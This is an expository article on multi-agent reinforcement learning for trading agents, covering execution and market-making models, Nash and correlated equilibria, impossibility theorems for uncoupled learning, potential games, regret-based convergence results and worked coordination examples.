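# Convergence and dimensionality problems in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and their consequences for cooperating trading agents

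## Learning agents, equilibria and trading tasks

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and increasingly favours actions that scored well. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, board games, road traffic and electronic markets as applications.

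In multi-agent reinforcement learning, every agent learns while its partners are also changing, so learning can be slow and may never converge. The number of possible combinations of actions also multiplies with each added agent. Both problems matter for trading, where the price one program gets depends on what the other programs in the market are doing.

### One agent with shares to sell

An execution agent is a trader that must buy or sell a set quantity by a deadline at the lowest cost. For example, a program might have to sell 1,000 shares within ten minutes, making one decision a minute. If it sells everything at once, it fills the highest bids and has to accept lower ones. The price movement that an agent's own trades cause is its price impact. Selling slowly reduces this impact but risks a fall in the price before the agent finishes. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*,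 by Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, reported the first large-scale empirical use of reinforcement learning on this problem, with a year and a half of millisecond order data from NASDAQ.

The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) it consists of the share of the holdings still left, the share of the time still left, the best prices to buy and to sell, and the imbalance between buying and selling orders near those prices. An action is what the agent does at one step, such as selling 100 shares now. The reward is the number that comes back. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* treats a buyer; with the sign of the price term turned round for a seller, its reward at each step is

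r = q (P − P₀) − c·d − k·I

where q is the quantity sold, P the average price obtained, P₀ the price when the task began, and d the depth of waiting orders that the sale consumed. I is the quantity left over at the deadline and enters only at the last step; c and k set the size of the two penalties. An agent that sells 100 shares at 49.98 after a starting price of 50.00 gets −2 from the first term.

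A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. It may pick a single action or give each possible action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) uses probabilities over the orders that a seller might place or cancel. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the task, so a sale that costs little now can still be a mistake if it leaves too much to sell at the last minute.

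There are two main ways to search for such a policy. One is to keep a value estimate, written Q(s, a): the total reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

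Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α is the learning rate, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the estimate for selling 100 shares now is −10, the sale brings a reward of −2, and the best estimate in the next state is −12. With γ = 1, the reward plus the best next estimate is −14. With α = 0.1, the current estimate moves a tenth of the way from −10 to −14, which gives −10.4.

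The other way is the policy gradient. The agent stores the policy itself as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and moves them in the direction that raises expected total reward J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ). In practice, it runs the policy for a while, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Many methods combine the two ways, using a value estimate (the critic) to score the choices of a policy (the actor).

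Q-learning has been proven to converge for a single agent under conditions that Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2010) list in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each pair of state and action must have its own table entry, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and every pair must be tried infinitely often. The underlying model also requires that the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each outcome, which is no longer true when a second agent is learning.

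### A second learner

When a second agent sells the same stock at the same time, the price each agent gets depends on the actions of both. The standard model for this is the Markov game (also "stochastic game"), in which several agents act at once. The combination of their actions at one step, called the joint action, determines each agent's reward and the next state. If two sellers can each sell only slowly or fast, there are four joint actions. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state.

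The table lists both sellers' rewards for each joint action, with the row seller's reward first. The rewards come from the game of Chicken in Albrecht and colleagues, but the players here are sellers instead of drivers.

| | Partner sells slowly | Partner sells fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sells slowly** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent sells fast** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most when the other agents' policies are held fixed. If its partner sells slowly, an agent's best response is to sell fast, which earns it 7 rather than 6. If its partner sells fast, the best response is to sell slowly, which earns it 2 rather than 0.

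A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent sells fast and earns 7 while the other sells slowly and earns 2. In the third, each agent sells fast with probability one third and has an expected reward of about 4.67. The definition gives no basis for choosing among the three, and each agent earns the most in a different one.

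A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser notion. It is a distribution over joint actions under which no agent can do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. For example, a random draw could pick "both slow", "only the first fast" or "only the second fast" with equal probability. If both agents follow the draw, each earns (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average. An agent that always sells fast instead would face a slow partner two times in three and earn 7 × 2/3, about 4.67. Always selling slowly also earns about 4.67, so neither agent gains by committing to one action. Albrecht and colleagues use the same draw to illustrate correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion in which an agent may reconsider after seeing its own instruction. The two notions coincide when each agent has only two actions.

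A learning experiment does not need anyone to draw the joint action. The distribution can be the frequency with which each joint action occurred during training, and under certain learning rules this distribution approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium even while the policies keep changing. Strictly, convergence means that the policies themselves settle. A result in which only their average over time settles is weaker, because the agents may never use the average policy.

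### Data about a partner that no longer exists

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of the environment. An agent trained this way is called an independent learner. The numbers in the table illustrate the problem with this approach.

During the early rounds, the partner sells slowly nine times in ten. The first seller therefore records an average of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 for selling fast and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 for selling slowly, so it shifts towards selling fast. The partner has a similar record and has also shifted, and now sells fast six times in ten. Selling fast now earns the first seller an average of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, and selling slowly earns 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. Selling slowly has become the better choice, but the first seller's estimate of 6.3 for selling fast still reflects the partner's earlier behaviour.

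Further data correct the estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, three more fast sales lower it to about 5.35 on average, which is below the 5.6 still recorded for selling slowly, so the seller switches back. But the partner has meanwhile been learning from the seller's fast selling, and may be switching back too.

This is non-stationarity: a change in the environment an agent faces, here caused by other agents' learning. The rules of the market stay the same throughout. From the first agent's side, the probability of the next state is

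P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

with the sum running over the partner's actions a₂. T is fixed. The partner's policy π₂ moves, and P₁ moves with it. A lone learner has a mild form of the problem, because its estimates rest on other estimates that are still improving; with several learners the odds themselves shift. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known convergence results cover only restricted kinds of game, and impossibility theorems limit how far anyone can extend them.

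When two agents train against each other's current policies, both act in the same market for a batch of steps and then update on that batch. The first agent's update is an improvement against the policy its partner used in that batch, but the agent then faces the partner's updated policy. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an execution agent and a market maker (a trader that quotes prices to buy and to sell) in this way on one order book. Each agent has its own neural network, so it learns about the other only through what it observes in the market. The alternative is to train a single agent against a pool of fixed policies, freeze the result, add it to the pool and repeat. This gives the learner a steady target during each round but requires many rounds.

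When agents train simultaneously, a good score is evidence of how well an agent performs with one partner at one stage of that partner's learning, but it does not show how the agent would perform with a partner it has not trained with.

### Three failures

Some pairs of learning agents never settle on stable policies. Suppose a large seller can trade in the morning or the afternoon, and a faster trader profits by selling just ahead of it. The fast trader learns to trade in the morning, so the seller moves to the afternoon. The fast trader follows, and the seller moves back. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one of the two can always gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, but learners that always take the action with the highest current estimate will keep switching instead of settling there.

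Policies can also settle where one agent could still gain by changing, so a flat learning curve does not show that they have reached an equilibrium. The two sellers in the table might both end up selling slowly, at 6 each, because they have stopped experimenting at random and no longer try a fast sale. Either would get 7 by switching alone. Each earns more than the 4.67 they would get in the equilibrium where both randomise, but the arrangement lasts only as long as neither looks for the improvement. Albrecht and colleagues describe checking for this by holding the other policies fixed and computing a best response for one agent, if necessary by training it afresh. If the new policy earns more than the old one, the pair was not at an equilibrium.

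Policies can also settle on an equilibrium with a poor payoff. Suppose two funds are unwinding the same position. If both are patient, they earn 4 each, and if both are hasty, they earn 2 each. If only one is patient, it earns 0 and the other earns 3. This game is known as Stag Hunt, and "both patient" and "both hasty" are both equilibria. At the start, each fund faces a partner that acts roughly at random, so patience earns an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and haste (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Both funds drift towards haste, which makes patience even less rewarding, and they stay there. Sometimes no better equilibrium exists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium gives each agent −3, although another joint action would give each of them −1.

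These failures need different remedies. Steadier updates may stop a cycle, but they do not help two funds that have converged on trading too quickly.

### Execution, market making and exchange

Most of the trading research uses a limit order book, an exchange's list of orders waiting at stated prices. The best bid is the highest offer to buy, and the best ask is the lowest offer to sell. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid price is the point halfway. A limit order has a stated price and waits in the book, while a market order trades at once against orders already there.

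The selling agent above has an execution task. It must trade a set quantity by a deadline, with a clear measure of cost, and its main choice is how to spread the trades over time. Two execution agents trading the same stock affect each other through price impact, even if neither can observe the other.

A market maker quotes a price to buy and a price to sell, rather than working through a set quantity. It earns the gap between the two prices and carries the risk of what it holds. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) defines the maker's basic reward as the distance between each trade's price and the mid-price, plus the change in value of the stock already held. A maker that buys 100 shares at 49.99 when the mid-price is 50.00 gains 1. If the mid-price then falls to 49.95, it loses 5 on the holding. The price falls after a maker buys more often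 than chance would suggest, because the most eager sellers include people with reason to expect a fall.

In an exchange of goods, agents that hold different things or value them differently trade until each has something it prefers. Peer-to-peer energy markets between households are a practical example. Albrecht and colleagues class trading in electronic markets as mixed-motive because the buyer and seller must agree on a price for either to gain, but each wants a price that favours itself.

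### Two senses of "cooperative"

In much of the technical literature the word describes the reward. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as the case in which all agents share a single, joint reward, and Buşoniu and colleagues call a game fully cooperative when the agents' reward functions are identical. This is common reward, where every agent receives the same reward signal in full. The other sense describes behaviour. Agents with own rewards, meaning a separate reward for each that may or may not agree with the others', can still act in a way that benefits them all, as the two sellers do when both sell slowly instead of taking the extra point. The behaviour need only benefit the agents, so two rival market makers that both keep their spreads wide are cooperating in this sense, even though their customers pay more to trade.

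With a common reward, no agent can gain at another's expense, but the agents still have to coordinate. Credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action, at which time, produced a reward, is also harder. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give the example of two agents that gather resources for a shared score. If one walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the score rises and the first agent learns to walk away. Individual rewards give each agent a clearer signal about its own actions, but they bring back the incentive to sell fast.

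Papers do not always say which kind they use. Maisonhaute and colleagues point to work that refers to a cooperative reward without making its structure clear. Lejmi's thesis is explicit, and it shows how much the two senses can differ. It splits a market maker into a "cooperative" desk of two agents, a quoter that posts prices and a risk manager that closes positions. Each agent's reward blends its own share of the desk's profit, set by a designed split, with the desk's total, rather than being the total alone. The split needs care because the risk manager's closing orders go through under the quoter's name, so in the basic accounting the quoter pays for trades it did not choose.

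When agents train in a simulator, designers can ease credit assignment with a central critic, which estimates value using all agents' information. After training, designers drop the critic, and each agent trades using only its own observations.

### What makes a trading problem large

A trading problem can be very small. In *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), a benchmark execution agent needs only the last price and the quantity still to trade, and its action is one number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the next order. Problems grow with the number of assets, price levels, possible order sizes, relevant past observations, and agents.

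The number of possible actions multiplies with each price level at which an agent can choose an order size. An agent that can place zero to nine lots at each of five prices on each side of the book has 10¹⁰ possible actions at every step. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a problem of this type, with orders of varying size across several price levels and a state that includes the full order book, the agent's queue positions and past order flow. Lejmi limits the quoter to a list of eighteen actions. An agent choosing from such a list in three markets at once would still have 18³ = 5,832 combinations.

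A trader never sees the whole state. Other traders' intentions are hidden, but recent order flow gives clues to them, so a good policy depends on the history of observations. Amato calculates how many policies this makes possible. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, an agent in a three-step task has seven histories to plan for and 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. A five-step task has 31 histories and more than two billion policies.

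Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Lejmi's quoter and risk manager, with eighteen and twenty-one actions, have 378 joint actions, and N agents with ten actions each have 10ᴺ. Researchers often respond by simplifying the problem before training. Mohl and colleagues report that stable training is difficult with general-purpose actions and observations of the full order book, so they give their two agents short lists of actions and a few summary statistics. A policy learned under such limits may be the best possible within them and still be far from the best way to trade.

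## Theorems on whether learners reach an equilibrium

In most multi-agent training, each agent updates its policy using its own rewards and its observations of the other agents, but not their rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) called such learning uncoupled in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* and proved that no smooth uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Later theorems show how far this result depends on its assumptions, and others identify games in which learners do converge.

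### One update rule for a family of games

Hart and Mas-Colell write an uncoupled rule as

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

where x lists the current policies of all agents, uᵢ is agent i's own payoff function, and ẋᵢ is the rate at which agent i's policy changes. The rule may use the other agents' exact policies, which is more than a trading program could observe, but it may not use their payoff functions. It does not even have to move the agent towards higher payoffs.

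Their main example is a three-agent game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. In trading terms, three sellers each choose to sell in the morning or the afternoon. Seller 1 earns a point by selling at a different time from seller 2, seller 2 by differing from seller 3, and seller 3 by differing from seller 1. With only two times to choose from, at least one seller always earns nothing and would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, each seller picks the morning with probability one half.

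Hart and Mas-Colell then vary the payoffs slightly. Let aᵢ, a number close to 1, be what seller i earns from a morning sale when the next seller in the ring sells in the afternoon, and let xᵢ be seller i's probability of selling in the morning. Seller 3 is willing to randomise only if both times earn it the same, which requires a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, or

x₁ = a₃ / (1 + a₃)

Seller 1's equilibrium probability is 0.5 when a₃ = 1 and about 0.524 when a₃ = 1.1. Its equilibrium policy therefore depends on seller 3's payoff, which seller 1's update cannot use.

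Suppose that some uncoupled rule converges in all of these games. If a₁ and a₂ stay at 1 while a₃ varies, the equilibrium probability stays at 0.5 for sellers 2 and 3 but varies over a range around 0.5 for seller 1. In each game, learning has to stop at that game's equilibrium. Seller 1 has the same payoff function in all of them, so it has the same update rule. Whenever sellers 2 and 3 are at 0.5, seller 1 must therefore stay wherever it is in that range. If a shock moves it from 0.5 to 0.52 in the original game, its own update does not bring it back. The same reasoning applies to the other two sellers.

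Near the equilibrium, a matrix approximates the learning process. The entry in row i and column j is how fast seller i's probability changes per unit of seller j's displacement from equilibrium. No seller reacts to its own displacement, so the diagonal is zero. Each seller reacts only to the next one in the ring, so the rows are (0, c, 0), (0, 0, d) and (e, 0, 0) for some numbers c, d and e.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the growth rates of small displacements, and a displacement shrinks to zero only if its eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero here, so their real parts cannot all be negative. For example, if c·d·e = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. The displacement with eigenvalue 1 grows, so the sellers drift away from the equilibrium.

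The theorem requires a smooth rule and an equilibrium to which nearby paths converge exponentially fast. Hart and Mas-Colell prove it for any family that contains all games close to the original one, so it still holds after small changes to the payoffs. They also give a version for two agents that each choose a point in a disk. Researchers already knew that particular rules, such as always moving towards the current best response, can fail to converge. All of those rules are uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell attribute their failure to the lack of information about other agents' payoffs.

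### What memory and randomness add

In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, only the policies change over time. Many practical algorithms also carry other quantities from step to step, such as a running average of past gradients. Control theorists call such rules higher-order, and some of them avoid the theorem's conclusion while remaining uncoupled.

Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, start from gradient play, in which each agent shifts its policy towards actions with higher current payoffs. They study games in which payoffs come from interactions between pairs of agents. At an equilibrium where every agent uses all its actions with positive probability, the diagonal of the matrix for gradient play sums to zero, so gradient play never settles there.

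The simplest remedy is to have each agent respond to a forecast of its payoffs. If p is the current payoff of an action and p⁻ the previous one, the agent updates as though the payoff were p + (p − p⁻). For instance, when the payoff from selling fast rises from 3.0 to 3.4, the agent reacts as though it were 3.8. The agent therefore starts to change direction before the payoffs do, which can damp a cycle. Shamma and co-authors had earlier used this kind of anticipation to reach the equilibrium of the three-agent game above.

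Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every isolated equilibrium of this fully mixed type, some higher-order rule leads the agents to it if they start nearby. The rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. Conversely, they prove that every higher-order gradient rule fails on some rescaled version of the three-agent game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026), they extend the positive result to finite games in general, including the case where an agent observes only the payoff of the action it took. They also construct pairs of games with different patterns of interaction, where any rule that is stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's.

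Extra memory helps only if it suits the game. A memory setting that stops two trading agents from cycling in one simulator may fail in another where different agents affect each other's prices.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that agents can also reach an equilibrium in fixed actions, whenever the game has one, if they experiment at random and remember the last two periods. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, review related procedures that bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game. In these procedures, the agents search through combinations of strategies until they find one that none of them has reason to leave. The search is slow with many agents. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that uncoupled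 learning can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents.

### A game with a loop of equilibria

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no continuous, deterministic rule that maps the agents' current policies to their next ones can guarantee convergence in every game, even if it is designed with full knowledge of the agents' payoffs. The theorem applies only to rules without memory or randomness, so it does not cover higher-order methods or random experimentation.

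Their proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986, in which two agents have three actions each. The row agent's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

When both agents play A, neither can gain by switching. The column agent would also earn 1 from C, so it can mix A and C in any proportion without disturbing the equilibrium. When the column agent plays only C and the row agent still plays A, the row agent is indifferent between A and B, which gives another range of equilibria. Continuing this way passes through six of the nine cells and returns to the start, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

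Suppose every path flowed into the loop, and the loop as a whole attracted everything around it. The flow would then continuously shrink the set of all possible policy pairs, which has no hole, onto a loop, which has one, and this is topologically impossible. Milionis and colleagues make the argument precise with the Conley index, a measure of the holes in the region around an attracting set.

The first of two important restrictions on this result is that the game is degenerate, meaning that some policies have more best responses than is normal for a game of that size. Such ties depend on exact numerical coincidences, and almost all games have none. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues also describe a rule that converges.

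The other restriction is the definition of convergence. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) restates it using a measure of progress, a number that falls along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium. The impossibility theorem requires this number to be equal at all equilibria that connect to one another, and hence all the way round the loop. Without that condition, a rule can easily converge in this game by picking one equilibrium on the loop and moving the agents straight towards it from any starting point. The distance to the chosen equilibrium then measures progress, but it varies around the loop.

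Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their numerical results extend it to values of ε up to about 0.09. This version doesn't depend on exact ties, because it holds for all games in a small region around the one above. However, it requires a rule under which the agents could keep returning to every approximate equilibrium and to no other point. A rule that brought the agents to rest at one exact equilibrium would not meet this requirement, although it would satisfy most designers.

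### Convergent rules that are hard to compute

For non-degenerate games, Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that converge from every starting point. One is the straight-line rule just mentioned. The other divides the space of policies into slices and directs the agents in each slice towards an equilibrium there, with blending near the boundaries to keep the rule continuous.

Calculating even one step of either rule apparently requires knowing the equilibria already. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two agents. The problem is PPAD-complete, which means that an algorithm solving it in polynomial time (time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem) would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class PPAD. Every PPAD problem is guaranteed to have a solution, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them, and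 the usual assumption is that none exists (P ≠ PPAD).

Biggar and colleagues prove that a fast way to compute the steps would overturn assumptions such as P ≠ PPAD. Under the straight-line rule, one step from any starting point defines a line that contains the target equilibrium, and they give a fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a known line. If the step were also fast to compute, the two calculations together would find an equilibrium quickly in any game, and P would equal PPAD.

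If each step of the slicing rule were fast to compute, there would be a fast randomised test for whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That question is NP-hard, so NP would then equal RP, which is also widely disbelieved. A third theorem applies beyond these two families. If a convergent rule and its measure of progress were both fast to compute in every game, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS.

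Their general claim, the Impossibility Conjecture, is still unproved. It holds that if any rule whose steps are quick to compute converges in every game, then P = PPAD. This is hard to prove because such a rule might take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, so its existence would not immediately provide a quick way to find one. Biggar and colleagues also prove that, if P ≠ PPAD, the most obvious kind of proof will fail. That proof would query the rule at selected points and compute an equilibrium from the answers, but the answers from some convergent rules reveal only what could be computed without them.

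These results make a universal training method unlikely. They do not show that learning must fail in a particular market, because each result concerns learning rules that have to work in every game.

### Games with a potential

Some games have a potential function, a single function that rises whenever any one agent makes a change that raises its own payoff. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives this standard definition, which goes back to Monderer and Shapley (1996). In an exact potential game, the potential rises by the same amount as the agent's payoff.

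The earlier game of Chicken between two sellers has an exact potential that equals 0 when both sell slowly, 1 when exactly one sells fast, and −1 when both sell fast. If one seller switches to selling fast while the other sells slowly, its payoff rises from 6 to 7 and the potential rises from 0 to 1. If the other seller then also switches, its payoff falls from 2 to 0 and the potential falls from 1 to −1.

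As long as the agents improve one at a time, each improvement raises the potential, so they cannot return to a combination of choices they have left. The game between the large seller and the faster trader that follows it between morning and afternoon has no potential. Four switches, each profitable for the trader that makes it, return the pair to its starting combination, and a potential would have to be higher there after the switches than before them, which is impossible.

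If agents have a common reward, the reward itself is the potential, because whatever raises it for one agent raises it for all. The common reward also explains why Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply. As they point out, an agent can learn something about the others' payoffs when attention is restricted to a special family of games. With a common reward, an agent's own payoff function is also everyone else's.

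Leonardos and co-authors (2022) extended the idea to Markov games. In a Markov potential game, if one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, the change in that agent's expected total reward equals the change in a single function of all the policies. Any Markov game in which all agents receive the same reward is a Markov potential game. According to *The Oversight Game*, their theorem shows that if each agent independently follows its own policy gradient, the agents converge to Nash equilibria from any starting point. They do so at a polynomial rate, meaning that the number of updates grows as a fixed power of the accuracy required rather than exponentially. Later work showed that the natural policy gradient, a variant of this method, converges in these games even with a constant learning rate.

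In a market, agents' own rewards will rarely match an exact potential, but they may come close. A Markov α-potential game allows the change in an agent's reward to differ from the change in the potential by up to α. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies learning in this wider class, with applications to congestion. Separate theorems, with their own conditions, cover linear-quadratic games, in which the state moves linearly and costs are quadratic.

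Convergence in a potential game does not guarantee a good payoff. The Stag Hunt between two funds also has an exact potential. It is 0 when both funds are patient and earn 4 each, −1 when only one is patient and earns 0 while the other earns 3, and 1 when both are hasty and earn 2 each. The potential is highest at the equilibrium with the lower payoffs because it adds up each fund's own gains from switching and leaves out the effect on the other fund.

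A common reward reduces this problem without removing it. With own rewards, patience is the better choice for a fund only if its partner is patient with a probability above 2/3. If both funds instead receive the total, which is 8 if both are patient, 4 if both are hasty and 3 if they differ, patience is better at any probability above 1/6. Two funds that begin by choosing at random would then learn to be patient. But if both begin with a strong tendency to be hasty, they will still converge on haste, since a fund that switches alone lowers the total from 4 to 3. Leonardos et al.'s theorem guarantees that policies settle in such games, but they may settle on either equilibrium.

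### What the record of play approaches

A game between two large traders with separate rewards may well have no potential function, and the traders' policies may keep changing. If the game has a single state and each trader learns by a low-regret method, the frequencies of their joint actions still approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Low regret means that no fixed action would have earned the trader much more over the whole run.

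This does not carry over easily to games with several states. Daskalakis and co-authors proved in 2023 that it is PPAD-hard to find even a rough approximation to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the distribution over joint actions depends only on the current state. This holds even for two agents that take turns. Regret is also harder to measure, because a log of what happened does not show how the market and the other agents would have responded to different actions. If a seller had traded faster in the morning, the order book would have been different by noon, and the other agents would have learned different policies from different data.

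D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by setting a weaker requirement. For each past visit to a state, they calculate how much an agent would have gained by taking one different action, if all agents had then continued with the policies they had at the time. They add up these gains for each action over all visits to the state and take the largest total. They then sum these largest totals, where positive, over agents and states, divide by the length of the run, and call the result adaptive Markov coarse regret.

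When this regret shrinks to zero, the record of states and policies approaches a set of distributions that D'Andrea and Light call Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose chance draws a set of policies, one for each agent, and then a state that occurs under them. An agent sees the state but not the drawn policies. It can either follow its drawn policy or commit to one fixed action for this step, and afterwards everyone follows the drawn policies. In equilibrium, no fixed action does better on average than the drawn policy in any state that occurs.

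D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard kinds of algorithm reach an equilibrium in any game with finitely many states and actions. The first is an actor–critic method that learns continuously. Each agent observes the joint action and its own reward, and updates its value estimates faster than its policy so that the estimates keep up with the changing policies. This result requires that every state can be reached from every other when all agents act at random. The second is a policy gradient method much like that of Leonardos and co-authors. Agents keep their policies fixed within each episode and need to observe only the state and their own actions and rewards.

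The guaranteed speeds are very different. For the policy gradient method, the expected regret falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so eight times as many episodes halve the bound. The bound grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the square root of the number of states. For the actor–critic method, the bound after T steps is proportional to T⁻ʳ, where r can be any number below

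1 / [2N(d + 1) + 4]

N is the number of agents and d is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With two agents and d = 5, r is below 1/28, and halving the bound takes more than 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many steps. The method may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this on any realistic timescale.

A trader who trained agents by one of these methods could conclude that, over a long enough run, no fixed change of action in a commonly visited state would have raised an agent's average result by much. This is a useful check on the training, but the measure weights each state by how often it occurred, so a large and persistent mistake in a rare state, such as a market crash, hardly affects it.

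The theorem also gives no guarantee about the policies at the end of the run. If the large seller and the faster trader from the earlier example chase each other between morning and afternoon for long enough, the log can show that both times were equally good on average for each of them. On any given day, though, one of the two times is clearly better, and a third trader that recognised where they were in the cycle could profit from it. Freezing the last pair of policies would leave one of them open to this kind of exploitation.

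If the policies settle and every state keeps a positive share of the visits, D'Andrea and Light prove that the limit is a Nash equilibrium from every state. They also prove a stronger result for large populations. If the next state depends on a weighted total of all agents' actions, and each of the N agents has equal weight, then the average behaviour in each state differs from the stationary equilibrium, which is hard to compute in general, by at most an amount proportional to 1/N. Many small traders in one market could fit this description if their combined orders drive the price, but two execution agents that each account for a large part of the day's volume would not.

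## Two cooperating learners followed by calculation

The theorems above cover families of games. In a model with two agents and a few numbers, we can follow the learning update by update and see where it goes wrong.

### Two traders and two venues

Suppose two traders at one firm each send an order to venue A or venue B. The firm earns 1 if they choose different venues and 0 if they choose the same venue, because their orders then compete. Both traders receive the firm's earnings as their reward.

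Both traders start at venue A, and after each round each trader switches to the best response to the other's last choice. The best response is always the other venue, so both move to B, then both move back to A, and so on forever. They earn 0 every round, although each switch would have been right if the other trader had stayed.

If they take turns instead, the first trader moves to B, the firm earns 1, and the second trader has no reason to move. The common reward is a potential function for this game, but this guarantees progress only when one agent changes at a time.

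Gradient learners change their probabilities gradually, which stops the switching. Let p be the first trader's probability of choosing A and q the second trader's. The expected reward is

J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

and its slope is 1 − 2q in p and 1 − 2p in q. If both traders start at 0.8 and use a step size of 0.1, both slopes are −0.6 and both probabilities fall to 0.74. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth at each update, so the traders settle at even odds and earn one half on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, because against a partner at even odds both venues pay the same. It is also the worst of the game's three equilibria.

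The outcome depends on the traders being exactly alike. If they start at 0.505 and 0.495, the gap between them grows by a fifth at each update, and after 26 updates one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. In most training, random sampling creates such a gap.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested Q-learners on an equivalent game, which pays 10 when the agents match and 0 otherwise. The agents favoured the action with the higher estimated value but still explored. They coordinated quickly, and over 100 trials they reached each of the two good equilibria about half the time.

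Some designs preserve the symmetry, however. If both traders run the same network on the same observations, p always equals q, so their expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half no matter how long they train. They need an input that tells them apart, such as a trader number.

### A climb that stops at 7

The venue game has no penalty for experimenting. Claus and Boutilier also designed a "climbing game" in which experimenting can bring large penalties. Both agents receive the payoff shown in the table. Each average is an action's expected payoff against a partner that chooses at random.

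| | b0 | b1 | b2 | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| **Average for B** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

Two desks that must switch to a new hedging arrangement together could face payoffs like these, with a large loss if only one switches.

The best joint action is (a0, b0), worth 11. But early in training, each agent faces a partner that acts almost at random, so a2 and b2 have the highest average payoffs. The agents therefore settle first on (a2, b2), worth 5. That is not an equilibrium, because B can get 6 by switching to b1. A can then get 7 by switching to a1. At (a1, b1), neither agent can gain by switching alone, so they stay there. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path in a run of about 2,500 interactions.

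Each shift has to wait until the partner explores less. Suppose A plays a2 except for a fraction ε of the time, when it tries a0 or a1 with equal probability. Then b1 earns B an average of

6(1 − ε) + (ε/2)(−30 + 7) = 6 − 17.5ε

while b2 earns 5 − 5ε. B prefers b1 only when ε is below 0.08. By the same calculation, A prefers a1 to a2 only when B explores less than about 5.4% of the time. But as exploration falls, each agent also tries the better action less often, and a shrinking learning rate gives each trial less weight. Claus and Boutilie­r point out that these delays can make the shifts very slow.

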